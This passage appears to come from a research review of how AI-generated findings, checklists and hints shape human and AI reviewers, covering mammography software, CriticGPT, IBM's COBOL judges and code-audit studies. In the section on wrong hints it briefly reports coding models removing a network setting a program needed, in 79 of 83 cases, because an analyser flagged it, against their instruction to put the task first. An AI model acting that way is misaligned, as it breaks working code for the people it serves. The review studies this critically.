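| Cancer, marked only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
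| Cancer, unmarked | 21% | 46% |
| No cancer, marked | 8% | 13% |
| No cancer, unmarked | 6% | 12% |

The biggest difference is for unmarked cancers. Some of the 30 cancers may have been impossible to see, and a panel of six experienced readers helped the researchers identify six of these. Excluding them changes recall for unmarked cancers to 33% with the software and 54% without it, so the gap remains.

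However, the readers with the software recalled fewer cases of every type, including correctly marked cancers, where the software should have helped. The researchers couldn't assign readers to the two groups at random, since they added the second group only after seeing the first group's results. Twelve of the 20 readers with the software were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 without it. One group may have been more reluctant to recall patients to begin with.

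The odds of recall (cases recalled divided by cases not recalled) allow a rough correction for differences between the two groups of people. In four of the five rows, the odds with the software were about half of those without it. For unmarked cancers, they were less than a third. If the general halving reflects a difference between the groups, that difference alone would lower the recall of unmarked cancers from 46% to about 31%. The absence of a mark would then account for the remaining 10 points of the 25-point loss. But the software may also have made its readers more cautious in general, in which case this correction removes part of its effect.

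This experiment can separate causes that the code review experiments can't. An unmarked mammogram has no mark to anchor on and no flagged finding after which a reader might stop looking. If misplaced marks had been the main problem, the loss should have been larger for cancers with marks in the wrong place than for unmarked cancers, but it was about half as large. This suggests that readers took the absence of marks as reassurance. The lower recall of unmarked healthy cases also fits this explanation, because reassured readers would raise fewer false alarms.

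Such trust was reasonable, given what these readers had seen before. In each set of 60 cases in the earlier trial, the software had left one or two cancers and between 6 and 11 healthy cases unmarked, so an unmarked case was a cancer at most a quarter of the time, and in some sets perhaps less than a tenth. In the new set, 9 of the 27 unmarked cases were cancers. The researchers hadn't warned anyone that the software would fail more often, and four of the ten readers who returned a questionnaire thought that it had missed the same proportion of cancers as before.

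Readers who take the absence of a software mark as a sign that an image is normal may search it less thoroughly, or they may notice an ambiguous sign and dismiss it because the software didn't mark it. Alberdi and colleagues considered both possible, and recall decisions alone can't show which happened. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* offers some evidence that software can influence how people judge what they find as well as how they search. In one of its experiments, people who had located a cancer were more likely to classify it as benign when the software had marked the wrong place. The same laboratory found this effect in some of its other experiments but not all.

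Later work supports the general concern. *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) summarises earlier research as showing that this kind of software helps when it is accurate, but that misses and false alarms increase when it fails. The paper adds that marks drawn on the image capture attention, which may make the problem worse.

### Newer studies with AI findings

Researchers at OpenAI have twice measured how people perform when shown an AI model's criticisms. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh et al., 2022) reports the earlier experiment, in which people looked for flaws in summaries of texts. Some summaries contained a deliberate, well-hidden flaw, which people found 45% of the time with eight suggestions from a model and 27% of the time without them.

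People with suggestions also reported about 50% more criticisms in total. They took about as many from the model as unaided people found, and wrote only about half as many of their own as unaided people did. This result is ambiguous in the same way as the experiment with ChatGPT's reviews, because the model may have listed flaws that people would otherwise have found themselves. People with suggestions did report slightly more valid new criticisms (0.24 per summary compared with 0.18), but the difference is within the margin of error, and some of these criticisms may have come from the model too.

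*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) did something similar with code that ChatGPT had written. Contractors with a median of five years' Python experience received a draft review from CriticGPT, a model trained to criticise code. They often kept or deleted its comments and less often added their own. The resulting reviews were more comprehensive than reviews people wrote alone, but no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's. The contractors mainly helped by removing some of its false alarms and trivial complaints. If they had searched as they would have alone and found defects that the model missed, the joint reviews should have been the most comprehensive. Either they searched less, or they had little to add to CriticGPT's findings.

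Omissions may be especially easy to miss with an aid that highlights code. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023) describes a tool that highlighted the parts of AI-written code most likely to need changes. Participants often dealt with the highlighted errors but submitted their code without fixing an omission, which the tool couldn't highlight because the code wasn't there. Missing code is hard to notice without highlights too, so this result doesn't show that the highlights caused the oversight.

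More recent trials in companies have measured review time and developers' preferences, but not how many unflagged defects people missed. In late 2024, Meta ran randomised trials of a tool that turns reviewers' comments into suggested fixes, described in *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025). Reviews took longer when reviewers could see the fixes, because they felt responsible for checking them. The delay disappeared when the tool collapsed the fixes by default. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), developers at WirelessCar, a Swedish company, tried an AI review that appeared at the start and an assistant they could consult when they wanted. They generally preferred the first, though it depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was.

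Trials in real workplaces can't easily measure what reviewers miss. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* explains that in breast screening, nobody knows about a missed cancer unless it shows up later. Experiments with known cancers or planted code defects avoid this problem but are less realistic. In October 2026, *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* still relied on the experiment by Tufano and colleagues when it warned against trusting AI reviews too much. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) calls for controlled studies of whether reviewers of AI-written changes defer too readily to automation.

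### Why the experiments disagree

Spadini and colleagues found no significant narrowing, Tufano and colleagues thought they saw it, and Alberdi and colleagues found a large loss. These results disagree less than they seem to. The interval for Spadini and colleagues' experiment includes a loss as large as the one Alberdi and colleagues found. Tufano and colleagues measured narrowing mostly by where reviewers commented, and the defects that reviewers added to the ones they were shown don't clearly show it.

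The experiments also differed in how strongly a missing comment or mark suggested that nothing was wrong. A colleague who leaves one comment hasn't claimed to have checked everything. A machine-written review of a whole program looks more complete, and the mammogram readers had learned from experience that their software rarely left a cancer unmarked. If reviewers' trust that unmarked material is fine is the main cause of narrowing, the loss should be smallest with the colleague's comment, larger with the program review, and largest with the mammograms. The results are roughly consistent with this, but the three experiments differ in too many other ways to establish it.

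This explanation has an awkward consequence. As a tool improves, its silence becomes better evidence that nothing is wrong, and reviewers have more reason to rely on it. They will then be less prepared for the defects it still misses. How much reliance is justified depends on the tool:

- Among the developers whom Newman and colleagues surveyed in 2026, 54% said that AI comments failed to catch all the important problems at least half the time.
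- In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), ChatGPT-4, by now an old model, identified only 10% of the problems that human reviewers had raised in 240 pull requests.
- *An Insight into Security Code Review with LLMs* (2024) cites a study in which a single security checker gave warnings for 52% of the changes that introduced vulnerabilities, and at least 76% of those warnings had nothing to do with the vulnerability.

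A reviewer would learn very little from the silence of either of the last two tools.

The kind of decision also matters. A mammogram reader has to make one choice about an ambiguous image, and the lack of a mark from the tool can sway them towards not recalling the patient. A code reviewer can make as many comments as they like, and once they have noticed that a program uses base 8 where it should use base 16, a tool's failure to flag the error is unlikely to change their mind. Reviewers who trust a tool to flag problems may therefore read less of the code, but that trust should have less effect on how they judge what they do read.

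Reviewers might avoid some of the loss by reading first and looking at the tool's findings afterwards. Tufano and colleagues recommend this order for code review, and according to *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, the US Food and Drug Administration required it for digital mammograms. Radiologists also had to keep their own findings even if the software hadn't marked them. But telling reviewers to read first may not be enough. Alberdi and colleagues told their readers to examine the films in the normal way before looking at the software's output, and those readers still recalled less than half as many of the cancers the software hadn't marked as the group that worked without the software.

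## An AI judge given a code checker's findings: the COBOL experiment

In December 2025, Fandina and colleagues gave four AI judges of COBOL programs the findings of a conventional code checker as hints, much as Tufano and colleagues had given human reviewers a machine-written review. With the hints, the judges covered more of the known defects, but they left out 30% to 55% of the findings they had reported without hints. The researchers took this as a sign that hints may narrow a judge's coverage. The experiment can't show whether that is right, because the researchers didn't measure how many findings a judge repeats when it assesses the same program twice without hints.

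### Turning missed defects into hints

IBM has a product that translates COBOL into Java, and its developers assess the translations with two kinds of automatic reviewer, described in *Quality Evaluation of COBOL to Java Code Transformation* (Froimovich, Gal and colleagues, 2025). A checker tests for one specific thing, for example whether the Java code reads every variable that the COBOL code reads. Its findings are nearly always correct, but it can't report anything it has no rule for. An AI judge can comment on anything but makes more mistakes. IBM ran both and listed their findings side by side.

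Fandina and colleagues, some of whom had worked on that system, instead passed a checker's findings to the judge. To decide what the checker should look for, they first studied what judges missed. They had a language model, mistral-medium-2505, write 100 COBOL programs with realistic errors, and human experts confirmed that the errors were there. Two judges that IBM already used in production then assessed the programs. The experts went through the assessments in several rounds, noting missed defects and revising their categories until these stopped changing. They ended up with six:

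| Category | Example of a defect that judges missed |
|---|---|
| Interface usage | A call to another program leaves out a parameter |
| Error handling | The program never checks whether a call succeeded |
| Resource handling | The program opens or closes a resource that the system should manage by itself |
| State management | The code for restarting after a failure uses the wrong control block, a record that the program shares with the system |
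| Access logic | A database search uses a value copied from an unrelated field |
| Input and output | The program writes to a file without checking that it is open for writing |

Many of these defects involve IMS, IBM's database and transaction system for mainframes, which is rare in the training data of general-purpose models. Besides omissions, the judges had trouble with defects that depend on lines far apart in the code and with operations in the wrong order, such as using a file before opening it.

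This is close to Fagan's recipe for a first checklist, except that Fagan sorted the errors inspectors had found, while the IBM experts sorted the errors judges had missed. The first weakness Laitenberger and colleagues saw in checklists is that they leave out whatever reviewers have always overlooked. Sorting missed errors partly avoids this, but the list is still limited to defects the experts noticed.

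The pattern-matching checker that came out of this work recognises more than 30 types of defect. The researchers added its messages to the judge's prompt as hints, in two ways. In the plain version, they added only the hints to the usual prompt. In the guided version, they also instructed the judge to address the hints in detail. For the payroll program, both prompts would include the message about line 40, but only the guided one would include an instruction to discuss it.

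The experiment would be hard to repeat exactly. The researchers write in one place that they put the plain hints at the top of the prompt and in another that they put them at the end, and the usual prompt is confidential. A prompt that Froimovich and colleagues published for judging Java translations gives some idea of what it might look like. Under that prompt, the judge must give a score from 1 to 7 and its reasoning, with a detailed explanation of anything wrong. The judge must also ignore certain things, such as missing EXIT statements, because people reading earlier assessments had found false alarms about them. So IBM was already telling its judges to ignore some parts of the code before anyone added hints.

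### The results, in two versions

For the test, the same model wrote 100 new programs, each with several subtle errors, and experts again confirmed the errors. The four judges ran on Llama 3 405B, Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss-120b, all old models by late 2026. Only Llama 3 405B had also been used in the search for missed defects, so the other three tested whether different models miss the same kinds of defects. Each judge assessed every program without hints, with plain hints and with guided hints.

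The researchers didn't know how many defects each program really contained. They therefore took as the total everything that either the checker or the unhinted judge had reported, counting a defect only once if both had reported it. They then calculated what share of this total each judge covered, and averaged the shares over the 100 programs. The current version of their paper gives quite different results from the first:

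| | Without hints | With hints |
|---|---|---|
| First version | 45–53% | 63–94.4% |
| Current version | 45–63% | 48–74.1% |

The current ranges cover all four judges, and the right-hand column also covers both kinds of prompt. The best result, 74.1%, came from gpt-oss-120b. If hints helped every judge, as the researchers report, the judge with the lowest result with hints, 48%, must have covered between 45% and 48% without them, so it gained at most three percentage points.

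The current version doesn't explain why the figures changed, or mention the earlier ones. Some arithmetic shows how big the change is. Suppose a judge covers a share n of the total without hints. The remaining 1 − n consists entirely of defects that only the checker reported. If the judge, once it has the hints, reports a share h of this remainder and repeats a share r of its own earlier findings, its coverage with hints is

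r × n + h × (1 − n)

Here r is the retention rate. To get from 45% to 94.4%, a judge would have to repeat at least 88% of its own findings, even if it also repeated every hint. Starting from 53%, it would have to repeat at least 89%. In the current version, no judge repeated more than about 70%. If the researchers defined the total the same way both times, either the judges gave different answers or the researchers matched the defects by a different standard. The current figures are the ones to use, but the best result has dropped 20 points without explanation, which is a reason to be cautious about all of them.

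### Joining the two lists

The total also makes the hinted judge hard to compare with anything else. In an invented program, the checker reports six defects and the unhinted judge five, and one defect is on both lists. The total is 6 + 5 − 1 = 10. Suppose that the judge repeats 90% of the hints, roughly what the best two judges managed with the guided prompt, and 67% of the four defects that only it had reported. Over many such programs, the averages would be:

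| | Checker only (5) | Both (1) | Judge only (4) | Total covered (10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checker | 5 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Judge without hints | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Judge with hints | 4.5 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 8.1 |
| Both lists joined | 5 | 1 | 4 | 10 |

The hints raise the judge's coverage from 50% to about 80%. Coverage is measured against the judge's and the checker's lists combined, so an engineer could reach 100% for any program by pasting one list under the other. A hinted judge can at best match that score, and the best one at IBM fell 26 points short.

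The joined lists can score 100% and still miss defects. If the invented program has another five defects that neither the checker nor the judge reported, the true detection rates are 33% for the judge without hints, 54% with them and 67% for the joined lists. If the hinted judge found two of those five, its coverage would not change, because they aren't part of the total. The researchers' calculation can therefore show that hints narrowed the judge's search, but it gives no credit if hints made the judge read more carefully and find defects outside that total that it had missed before.

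False alarms distort the total in the other direction. Froimovich and colleagues give an example in which they put three faults into a Java translation: it read a customer number incorrectly, caught the wrong type of exception and passed a wrong value to the command that ends the program after an error. The checkers found the first and third faults. The judge found the second, but it described the code with the third fault as correct and reported a nonexistent problem with unassigned variables. The combined lists contain all three faults and one false alarm.

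By the later experiment's measure, this example has four defects, because the false alarm counts as one. The unhinted judge scores 50%, though it found only one of the three real faults. If the judge reported exactly the three real faults when given a hint, it would score 75%. But its retention rate would be only 50%, because it dropped the false alarm, one of the two findings it made without the hint, so a flawless review would look like narrowing.

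The overlap between two reviewers' findings can be used to estimate how many defects both missed. If the checker and the judge worked independently, the share of the checker's findings that the judge also reported would be a fair estimate of the share of all defects that the judge reports. In the invented program, the judge reported one of the checker's six findings, which would suggest that it finds about a sixth of all defects and that its five findings imply a total of around 30. That is surely too high, because the researchers built the checker around what judges miss, so the two lists overlap less than those of independent reviewers would. Repeated runs of one reviewer avoid that particular problem. Wu, Eykholt and colleagues (2026), in *The History Is the Detector*, ran an AI vulnerability scanner ten times on the same code, collected 243 different findings and estimated that it could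 find about 302 in total.

Experts had confirmed the intended errors in all 100 test programs, so Fandina and colleagues could more simply have scored every judge against those planted defects and added other real ones as they came up, as Laitenberger and colleagues did at Bosch. This would have given separate figures for the gain on targeted defects and the loss on untargeted ones.

Even then, the checker would probably target a larger share of the defects than it would in practice. The same model wrote both the programs the experts used to compile their list and the test programs, and it was told to include realistic errors each time. A program that bank employees have been patching for 40 years may well have other kinds of defect. If the checker covers a smaller share of those, its hints will help less, and any loss on the defects it doesn't cover will matter more.

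In *Benchmarking LLM-Based Static Analysis for Secure Smart Contract Development*, Susan, Arusoaie and Lucanu (2026) tested 15 models on smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. They concluded that giving the models a conventional tool's report as a hint brought "little benefit over running analysis tools and LLMs independently".

There are still reasons to prefer one hinted review to two lists. The checker's messages are terse, and a judge can explain why a missing status check matters in this particular program. Fandina and colleagues report that the explanations became richer and more accurate with hints, though they give no measurements. A judge might also recognise some of the checker's false alarms and give a more accurate score. In the example from Froimovich and colleagues, the judge missed two of the three faults and gave the translation 5 out of 7, which stands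 for minor errors. Joining the lists doesn't change that score, but a judge that knew about the other two faults might have lowered it. The scores matter at IBM because managers use them to compare versions of the translator. But the hint experiment measured only coverage, so we don't know whether hints made the scores more accurate.

A team could get most of these benefits without risking the judge's own findings by first having the judge assess the program with no hints, then asking it in a second call to explain the checker's findings and revise the score. Tufano and colleagues recommend the same order for people, but it is easier to enforce with an AI judge, which can't see hints that are left out of its first prompt.

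### Did the hints narrow the judges' coverage?

To test whether the judges still reported their own findings when given hints, the researchers listed the defects in each explanation written without hints. They then had gpt-oss-120b check whether the same judge's explanation with guided hints included each defect or a similar one. DeepSeek-V3 retained 70% of its defects, gpt-oss-120b retained 67%, and the judge with the lowest rate retained about 45%. The researchers concluded that the hints had "altered the judges' focus", so that the judges gave less priority to defects without a hint.

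Elsewhere in the paper they write that performance on defects reported only by the judge, and on those reported by both the judge and the checker, "remained stable or improved slightly". This is hard to reconcile with a retention rate of 45–70%. It can't be a comparison with the unhinted judge, which by definition reported all of these defects and so left no room for improvement. The sentence might compare the guided prompt with the plain one, or it may be left over from the first version. A judge that found half of the defects unaided, kept them all when given hints and added 90% of the rest would reach 95%, which is almost exactly the best result in that version.

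The current coverage figures don't suggest stability. With the guided prompt, gpt-oss-120b repeated more than 90% of the checker's findings, yet its coverage was only 74.1%. Putting 0.9 for h in the formula gives a retention rate of 55% if the judge covered 45% of the total without hints, and 65% if it covered 63%. Both are near the 67% that the researchers measured separately. So the judge left out about a third, or somewhat more, of what it had reported without hints. It is unclear whether the hints were the reason.

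The difficulty is that a defect got onto the list of the judge's own findings only because the judge happened to report it in one particular run. Suppose a program has eight defects that the checker doesn't cover, and the judge has an even chance of reporting each one in any run. Without hints, it reports four on average. If the hints have no effect on these defects, it also reports four on average with hints, but only about two of them will be the same as before. The retention rate is then 50%, even though the judge finds just as many defects.

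Most judges are presumably more consistent than a coin. But consider one that has a 90% chance of reporting each of four obvious defects and a 20% chance of reporting each of eight obscure ones. In general, if p is the chance of reporting a given defect, the expected share of findings that a judge repeats in a second run is the sum of p² over all the defects, divided by the sum of p. For this judge it is

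(4 × 0.81 + 8 × 0.04) / (4 × 0.9 + 8 × 0.2) = 3.56 / 5.2 ≈ 0.68

So this judge would have a retention rate of 68% even if the hints had no effect, slightly higher than gpt-oss-120b's rate with real hints.

The Maryland experiment avoided this problem because it used a fixed list of known defects, which did not depend on what the readers found. Porter and colleagues reported in 1995 that scenario readers did no worse than other readers on the untargeted defects in that list.

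To correct for ordinary variation, one has to know how many of its findings a judge repeats when nothing changes. If the hints reduce the chance of reporting every untargeted defect by the same proportion, the retention rate equals this repeat rate multiplied by whatever fraction of the chance is left. Dividing the retention rate by the repeat rate therefore shows how much the hints took away:

| Repeat rate without hints | Loss due to hints if retention is 67% | Loss due to hints if retention is 45% |
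|---|---|---|
| 100% | 33% | 55% |
| 80% | 16% | 44% |
| 70% | 4% | 36% |

If judges always repeat their findings exactly, the hints reduce gpt-oss-120b's ability to find other defects by a third. If it would repeat only 70% of its findings even without hints, the reduction is almost zero. At the same 70% rate, the judge with the lowest retention rate would still lose more than a third of its ability. Its loss would disappear only if its repeat rate were about 45%.

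Repeat rates of 70% or 80% are quite plausible. Two identical runs of the scanner that Wu and colleagues tested shared 79% of their findings, and Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026), in *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, found that half of the reports outside their reference list appeared in only one of five identical scans. IBM's judges may be steadier than that. Fandina, Farchi and colleagues wrote in *Automated Validation of LLM-based Evaluators for Software Engineering Artifacts* (2025) that IBM runs its judges with greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next piece of text instead of drawing one at random. They chose it for "determinism, stability, and consistency". Three of the four models in the hint experiment were among those they tested this way.

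However, greedy decoding doesn't guarantee identical answers. The experiments in *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) used an equivalent setting, but the model Claude Opus 4.6 still produced 6 to 11 different versions of its code in each experiment, all of which worked.

More importantly, even a judge that always gives the same answer to the same prompt may answer differently when the prompt changes, whatever the change is about. The hinted prompt was longer than the usual one, and the guided version also had new instructions. *Trusting the Tool*, which had models audit C and C++ functions for vulnerabilities, sorted the functions by the model's original verdict and found that prompt changes with no relevant content reversed verdicts about as often as the tool's notes did. A retention rate involves the same kind of sorting, because it starts from what the judge first reported.

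The right control is therefore a second unhinted run with irrelevant text of the same length in place of the hints. For 100 programs and four judges, this would take 400 more assessments, which would cost much less than recruiting 400 more programmers. If each program had four judge-only defects, as in the invented case, each judge would have 400 of them, and the margin of error on its retention rate could be about five percentage points, or somewhat more because defects in the same program aren't independent. None of the experiments on narrowing in human reviewers was nearly as precise.

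The same control would also help with errors in matching. One of the four judges, gpt-oss-120b, also decided whether a defect in one explanation was the same as a defect in another. It may match defects more easily when they are described in its own wording, which would inflate its retention rate, although DeepSeek-V3 had a slightly higher rate. If the matcher misses one in ten defects because the judge has reworded them, a judge that repeated every defect would get a retention rate of only 90%. If the matcher is too lenient, it will accept a hinted defect as a match for a different defect of a similar kind. Passing two unhinted explanations through the same matcher would show how much of the apparent loss comes from missed matches.

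DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss-120b repeated the most hints and also had the highest retention rates. If a judge had a fixed amount of attention and used it on the hints, these two should have kept the fewest of their own findings. This is weak evidence about the cause of low retention, because with only four judges it could be a coincidence, and stronger models may be better at both. But it fits the idea that low retention reflects an unsteady judge at least as well as the idea that hints crowd out other findings. The researchers write that a low rate may be a sign of instability or of too much dependence on the prompt, though their conclusions mention only the shift of focus.

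If the hints did make the judge report fewer other problems, it may still have noticed them. Its task was probably to justify a score, as in the prompt that Froimovich and colleagues published, and not to list every defect. A judge with five hints to discuss in detail may notice a sixth problem but leave it out because the five are enough to justify a low score, or because the explanation is already long. The retention rate would fall just as it would if the judge had never noticed the problem, but this would be much easier to fix, since the prompt could ask for a complete list. Human reviewers in the earlier experiments had less reason to leave problems out, since their task was to report defects.

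### Hints that are wrong

All the hints in the experiment came from the checker, and the researchers added no false ones. They describe the hints as very precise but give no false alarm rate. Froimovich and colleagues acknowledge that some of their own checkers raise false alarms in rare cases where the Java code has good reason to differ from the COBOL.

This makes it hard to interpret the best judges' 90% take-up of hints. They may have checked the code each time and agreed, or just copied the hints into their explanations. Coverage is the same in both cases. It even falls when a judge correctly rejects a hint, because the total includes the checker's false alarms. The guided prompt, which requires the judge to address the hints, could raise coverage just by making copying more likely.

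Other tools are wrong much more often. According to *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026), about half of an analyser's flags on one set of working programs were false alarms. Models writing code tended to obey the analyser anyway. In 79 of 83 cases, they removed a network setting that the program needed because the analyser had flagged it, although they had been told to put the task first. The models in *Trusting the Tool*, whose job was to audit code, were more sceptical. False alarms never significantly reduced their accuracy, but false assurances that code was safe did. A COBOL judge also has the auditor's job, so it may be sceptical of false hints too, but its prompt, like the code writers', orders it to act on what the tool reports.

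Fandina and colleagues could have tested whether a judge verifies its hints by adding one invented hint to each prompt, such as a warning about an unchecked file in a program that checks all its files. If the judge accepted 90% of the real hints and 10% of the invented ones, it would be checking them against the code. If it accepted 90% of both, an engineer would learn nothing from its agreement and could just read the checker's list.

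## AI judges given checklists, detailed instructions and other tools' findings

The COBOL experiment left it unclear whether hints made the judges overlook other defects. Other experiments provide some of the missing evidence. Some compare judges with and without an aid on items of known quality, some give judges hints that are false or point away from the defect, and some run the same prompt several times. None does all three, and the experiments on checklists mostly use ordinary text.

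### Adding up yes-or-no answers

A judge that scores a text from 1 to 5 has to weigh everything at once, and two judges may use the scale differently. *CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) replaces the single rating with a list of yes-or-no questions. A person first splits a quality such as fluency into parts and writes a question for each. A language model then adds variations and more specific questions. For example, it might derive a question about the spelling of names from "Are all words in the sentence spelled correctly?" The model also removes questions that overlap or don't fit the quality. The judge answers the remaining questions, about 25 per quality, and the score is the share of "yes" answers.

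Lee and colleagues tried this with 12 AI judges on summaries and chat replies that people had already rated. For the summaries, every judge came closer to the human ratings with the list than with an established method that uses a scale from 1 to 5. The average correlation rose from 0.40 to 0.48, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. GPT-4o improved from 0.32 to 0.50, but GPT-4 Turbo improved only from 0.51 to 0.52.

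The judges also agreed more with each other, though how much more depends on the statistic. Krippendorff's alpha, a common measure of agreement, rose from 0.09 to 0.48 for the 12 judges on the summaries. Fleiss' kappa, another common measure, rose from 0.19 to 0.48 on the summaries but only from 0.34 to 0.45 on the chat replies. Higher agreement is weak evidence of better detection, because judges who all answer the same 25 questions will also agree when they all ignore a problem those questions don't cover.

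Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) got more mixed results in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* They had GPT-4o write a checklist for each task in six ways, for example with more items or more specific ones. Eight judges (GPT-4o and seven smaller models) answered "yes", "no" or "not applicable" to each item and then gave an overall verdict.

When the judges had to pick the better of two responses, six of the eight did worst without a checklist. If checklists made no difference, only about one in seven would be expected to. But when the judges had to score single responses from 1 to 5, at least seven of the eight did neither best nor worst without a checklist. Some kinds of checklist helped and others hurt, and the best kind varied from judge to judge. The human raters didn't agree closely with one another on this task, so it was a rough test.

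The researchers also tried giving a judge a checklist only for items on which its answers varied enough across ten evaluations without one. For pairs of responses, this made a significant difference in 20 of 48 combinations of judge and checklist type, but for single responses it made no significant difference in any of the 48. The researchers suggest that judges may already consider what the checklist covers, which is also how Hatton explained his null result with engineers.

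Harmful checklist items are hard to identify by reading them. In checklists that had moved one small judge away from the human scores, about 40% of the items did some harm, meaning that removing the item brought the judge closer to those scores. Most made little difference. When the researchers read 204 of the most harmful items, they considered 87% usable.

### Flaws that no question covers

Suppose a judge assesses the payroll program with 20 questions, one about file errors and none about counters. A perfect judge will answer "no" once, for the unchecked file in line 40, and the program will score 0.95. Once the programmer adds the check, the score will be 1.00, although line 48 still divides by zero. The judge may well have noticed the division, but it cannot report it by answering these questions when the score only counts "yes" answers. Equal weights cause a related problem, since an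 error that ruins the program lowers the score no more than an unclear variable name.

Lee and colleagues give a real example of this. In a chat about a concert so bad that audience members sued, the reply was that it had been "really cool". The judge answered "yes" to seven of eight questions about naturalness, for a score of 0.88. The questions covered things like grammar, repetition and jargon, but none was about whether the reaction made sense. The human raters also gave the reply full marks for naturalness. A checklist for some other quality might catch the problem, but only if its author had thought of it.

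The judges in the experiment by Furuhashi and colleagues had more freedom because they gave their own verdict after answering the questions, so an unlisted flaw could still affect it. An experimenter could test the effect of this difference by planting listed and unlisted flaws and comparing the two kinds of scoring. Neither study did so, even though checklist methods are multiplying. *AutoChecklist* (2026) describes a software library with ready-made versions of ten published checklist methods.

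The closest thing to such a test on code is a pilot experiment in *Trusting the Tool*. The researchers built an analyser that lists the risky operations in a C or C++ function, such as array accesses and divisions, the checks that protect each one, and what the function doesn't guarantee. The model DeepSeek-chat audited 30 pairs of functions, each a vulnerable version and its repair. To get a pair right, it had to flag the vulnerable version and clear the repaired one.

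- Without notes, it got 10 pairs right.
- With the analyser's notes, it got 11 right.
- With the same notes presented as a checklist to work through, it got only 5 or 6 right, because it declared more functions safe once it had finished the list.

This looks like early stopping, which may also have affected the students at Ibadan, but the pilot had only 30 pairs. Even if the checklist lost pairs and gained none, a drop from 11 to 6 would give a p-value of 0.06, and a drop to 5 would give 0.03. The pilot also didn't separate vulnerabilities on the list from those it left out. The judge may have reached the right item and wrongly ticked it off, which would be a mistake but not narrowing.

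Naming a class of defect has a clearer benefit. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on four WordPress plugins, each with one known vulnerability. Some prompts mentioned only a general list of common web vulnerabilities, while others named the right class, such as SQL injection. The models did better overall with the specific prompts, much as a one-sentence instruction about security helped the developers whom Braz and colleagues studied. Claude Opus 4.6 and the Qwen models also reported fewer findings with the specific prompts. The hint may have narrowed what they noticed, or they may simply have followed the instruction to look for a single class. The researchers verified only the known vulnerability in each plugin, so it is unclear how many of the missing findings were real.

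The models missed one of the four vulnerabilities in all 90 attempts, although the prompt named its class in 36 of them. A hint about what to look for doesn't help a judge that can't recognise the problem, as with the developers who didn't know that MD5 was unsafe.

### Asking for explanations and corrections

Engineers usually want an AI judge to explain its verdict, and they often expect that explaining will make the verdict better. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, found that it can make the judge reject far more correct code. They took over 700 programming tasks from three standard collections and paired a correct solution to each with a faulty one. Five models, all now old, judged whether each program met its written requirement, without running it. There were three prompts: one for a bare yes or no, one that added an explanation, and a full prompt that also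 requested corrected code if the answer was no. These are the results for one collection, HumanEval:

| Judge | Correct code rejected, verdict only | Correct code rejected, full prompt | Faulty code accepted, verdict only | Faulty code accepted, full prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 73% | 2.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 26% | 34% | 8.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26% | 36% | 2.4% | 0.6% |
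| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 84% | 17.1% | 6.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 36% | 49% | 6.7% | 4.9% |

Every judge became stricter with the full prompt. GPT-4o accepted no faulty programs, down from four with the short prompt, but it rejected 120 correct ones, up from 43. Half of the programs were faulty, so 79% of its rejections were right with the short prompt and 58% with the full one. In practice, faulty programs may be much rarer. If one in ten were faulty and the error rates stayed the same, 29% of rejections would be right with the short prompt and 13% with the full one.

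The explanation probably didn't cause the change. Both longer prompts required the verdict first, so the judge had already given it when it began to explain. More likely, a request to explain what is wrong and fix it suggests that something is wrong. Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 wrong rejections by the reason given. In 48% of them, the reason was a supposed logic error in the program, often without an example of an input that would fail. In another 14%, it was a requirement that the judge had invented.

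When the detection rate is based on verdicts alone, a stricter judge also gets credit for defects it hasn't found. If it rejects 73% of correct programs, it will probably reject many faulty ones without identifying the fault. When GPT-4o correctly rejected a faulty HumanEval program with the full prompt, its explanation matched the actual type of fault only 59% of the time.

The guided prompt in the COBOL experiment might likewise have made the judges more critical in general, but Fandina and colleagues didn't measure false alarms.

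Longer instructions don't always have such a strong effect. Neef and colleagues compared simple prompts with advanced ones that contained a more detailed role and a four-step procedure, and found little difference in detection. But their judges produced a full report in both cases, so the comparison tests the length of the instructions, not the effect of requiring an explanation.

Some judges make the opposite error and accept wrong code. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) had eight models judge 2,686 Java and Python functions written by people or by the same models. They tried four prompts, and their best judge, GPT-4-turbo, still accepted half of the wrong implementations. A prompt that makes a judge stricter could help in such cases. The contrast with Jin and Chen's results may come from the models or from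 the programs, but it shows that the same instruction can't be right for every judge.

### Notes from a static analyser

After its pilot, *Trusting the Tool* reports a much larger experiment, with 916 pairs of functions and 11 model configurations, that varied only the analyser's notes. Without any notes, DeepSeek-chat found 45% of the vulnerable functions. Its overall accuracy, which counts both vulnerable functions flagged and repaired functions cleared, rose by 2 percentage points (95% interval −3 to +7) when all the notes were present and true, and by 6 points (−1 to +12) when the notes covered only the operations that the repair had affected.

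A second DeepSeek model, which reasons before it answers, instead raised too many false alarms. It found 78% of the vulnerable functions but cleared only 36% of the repaired ones. Notes on the relevant operations mainly helped by reducing these false alarms. The share of repaired functions it cleared rose by 13 percentage points, while its detection rate fell by a statistically insignificant 4 points.

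The gains in accuracy are much smaller than the best gains in coverage with the COBOL hints. One reason could be that a judge can raise its coverage just by repeating its hints, while these judges had to reach a correct verdict about the whole function. The notes were also less direct. For example, a note might be that a function doesn't check an index, which is harmless if the calling code does.

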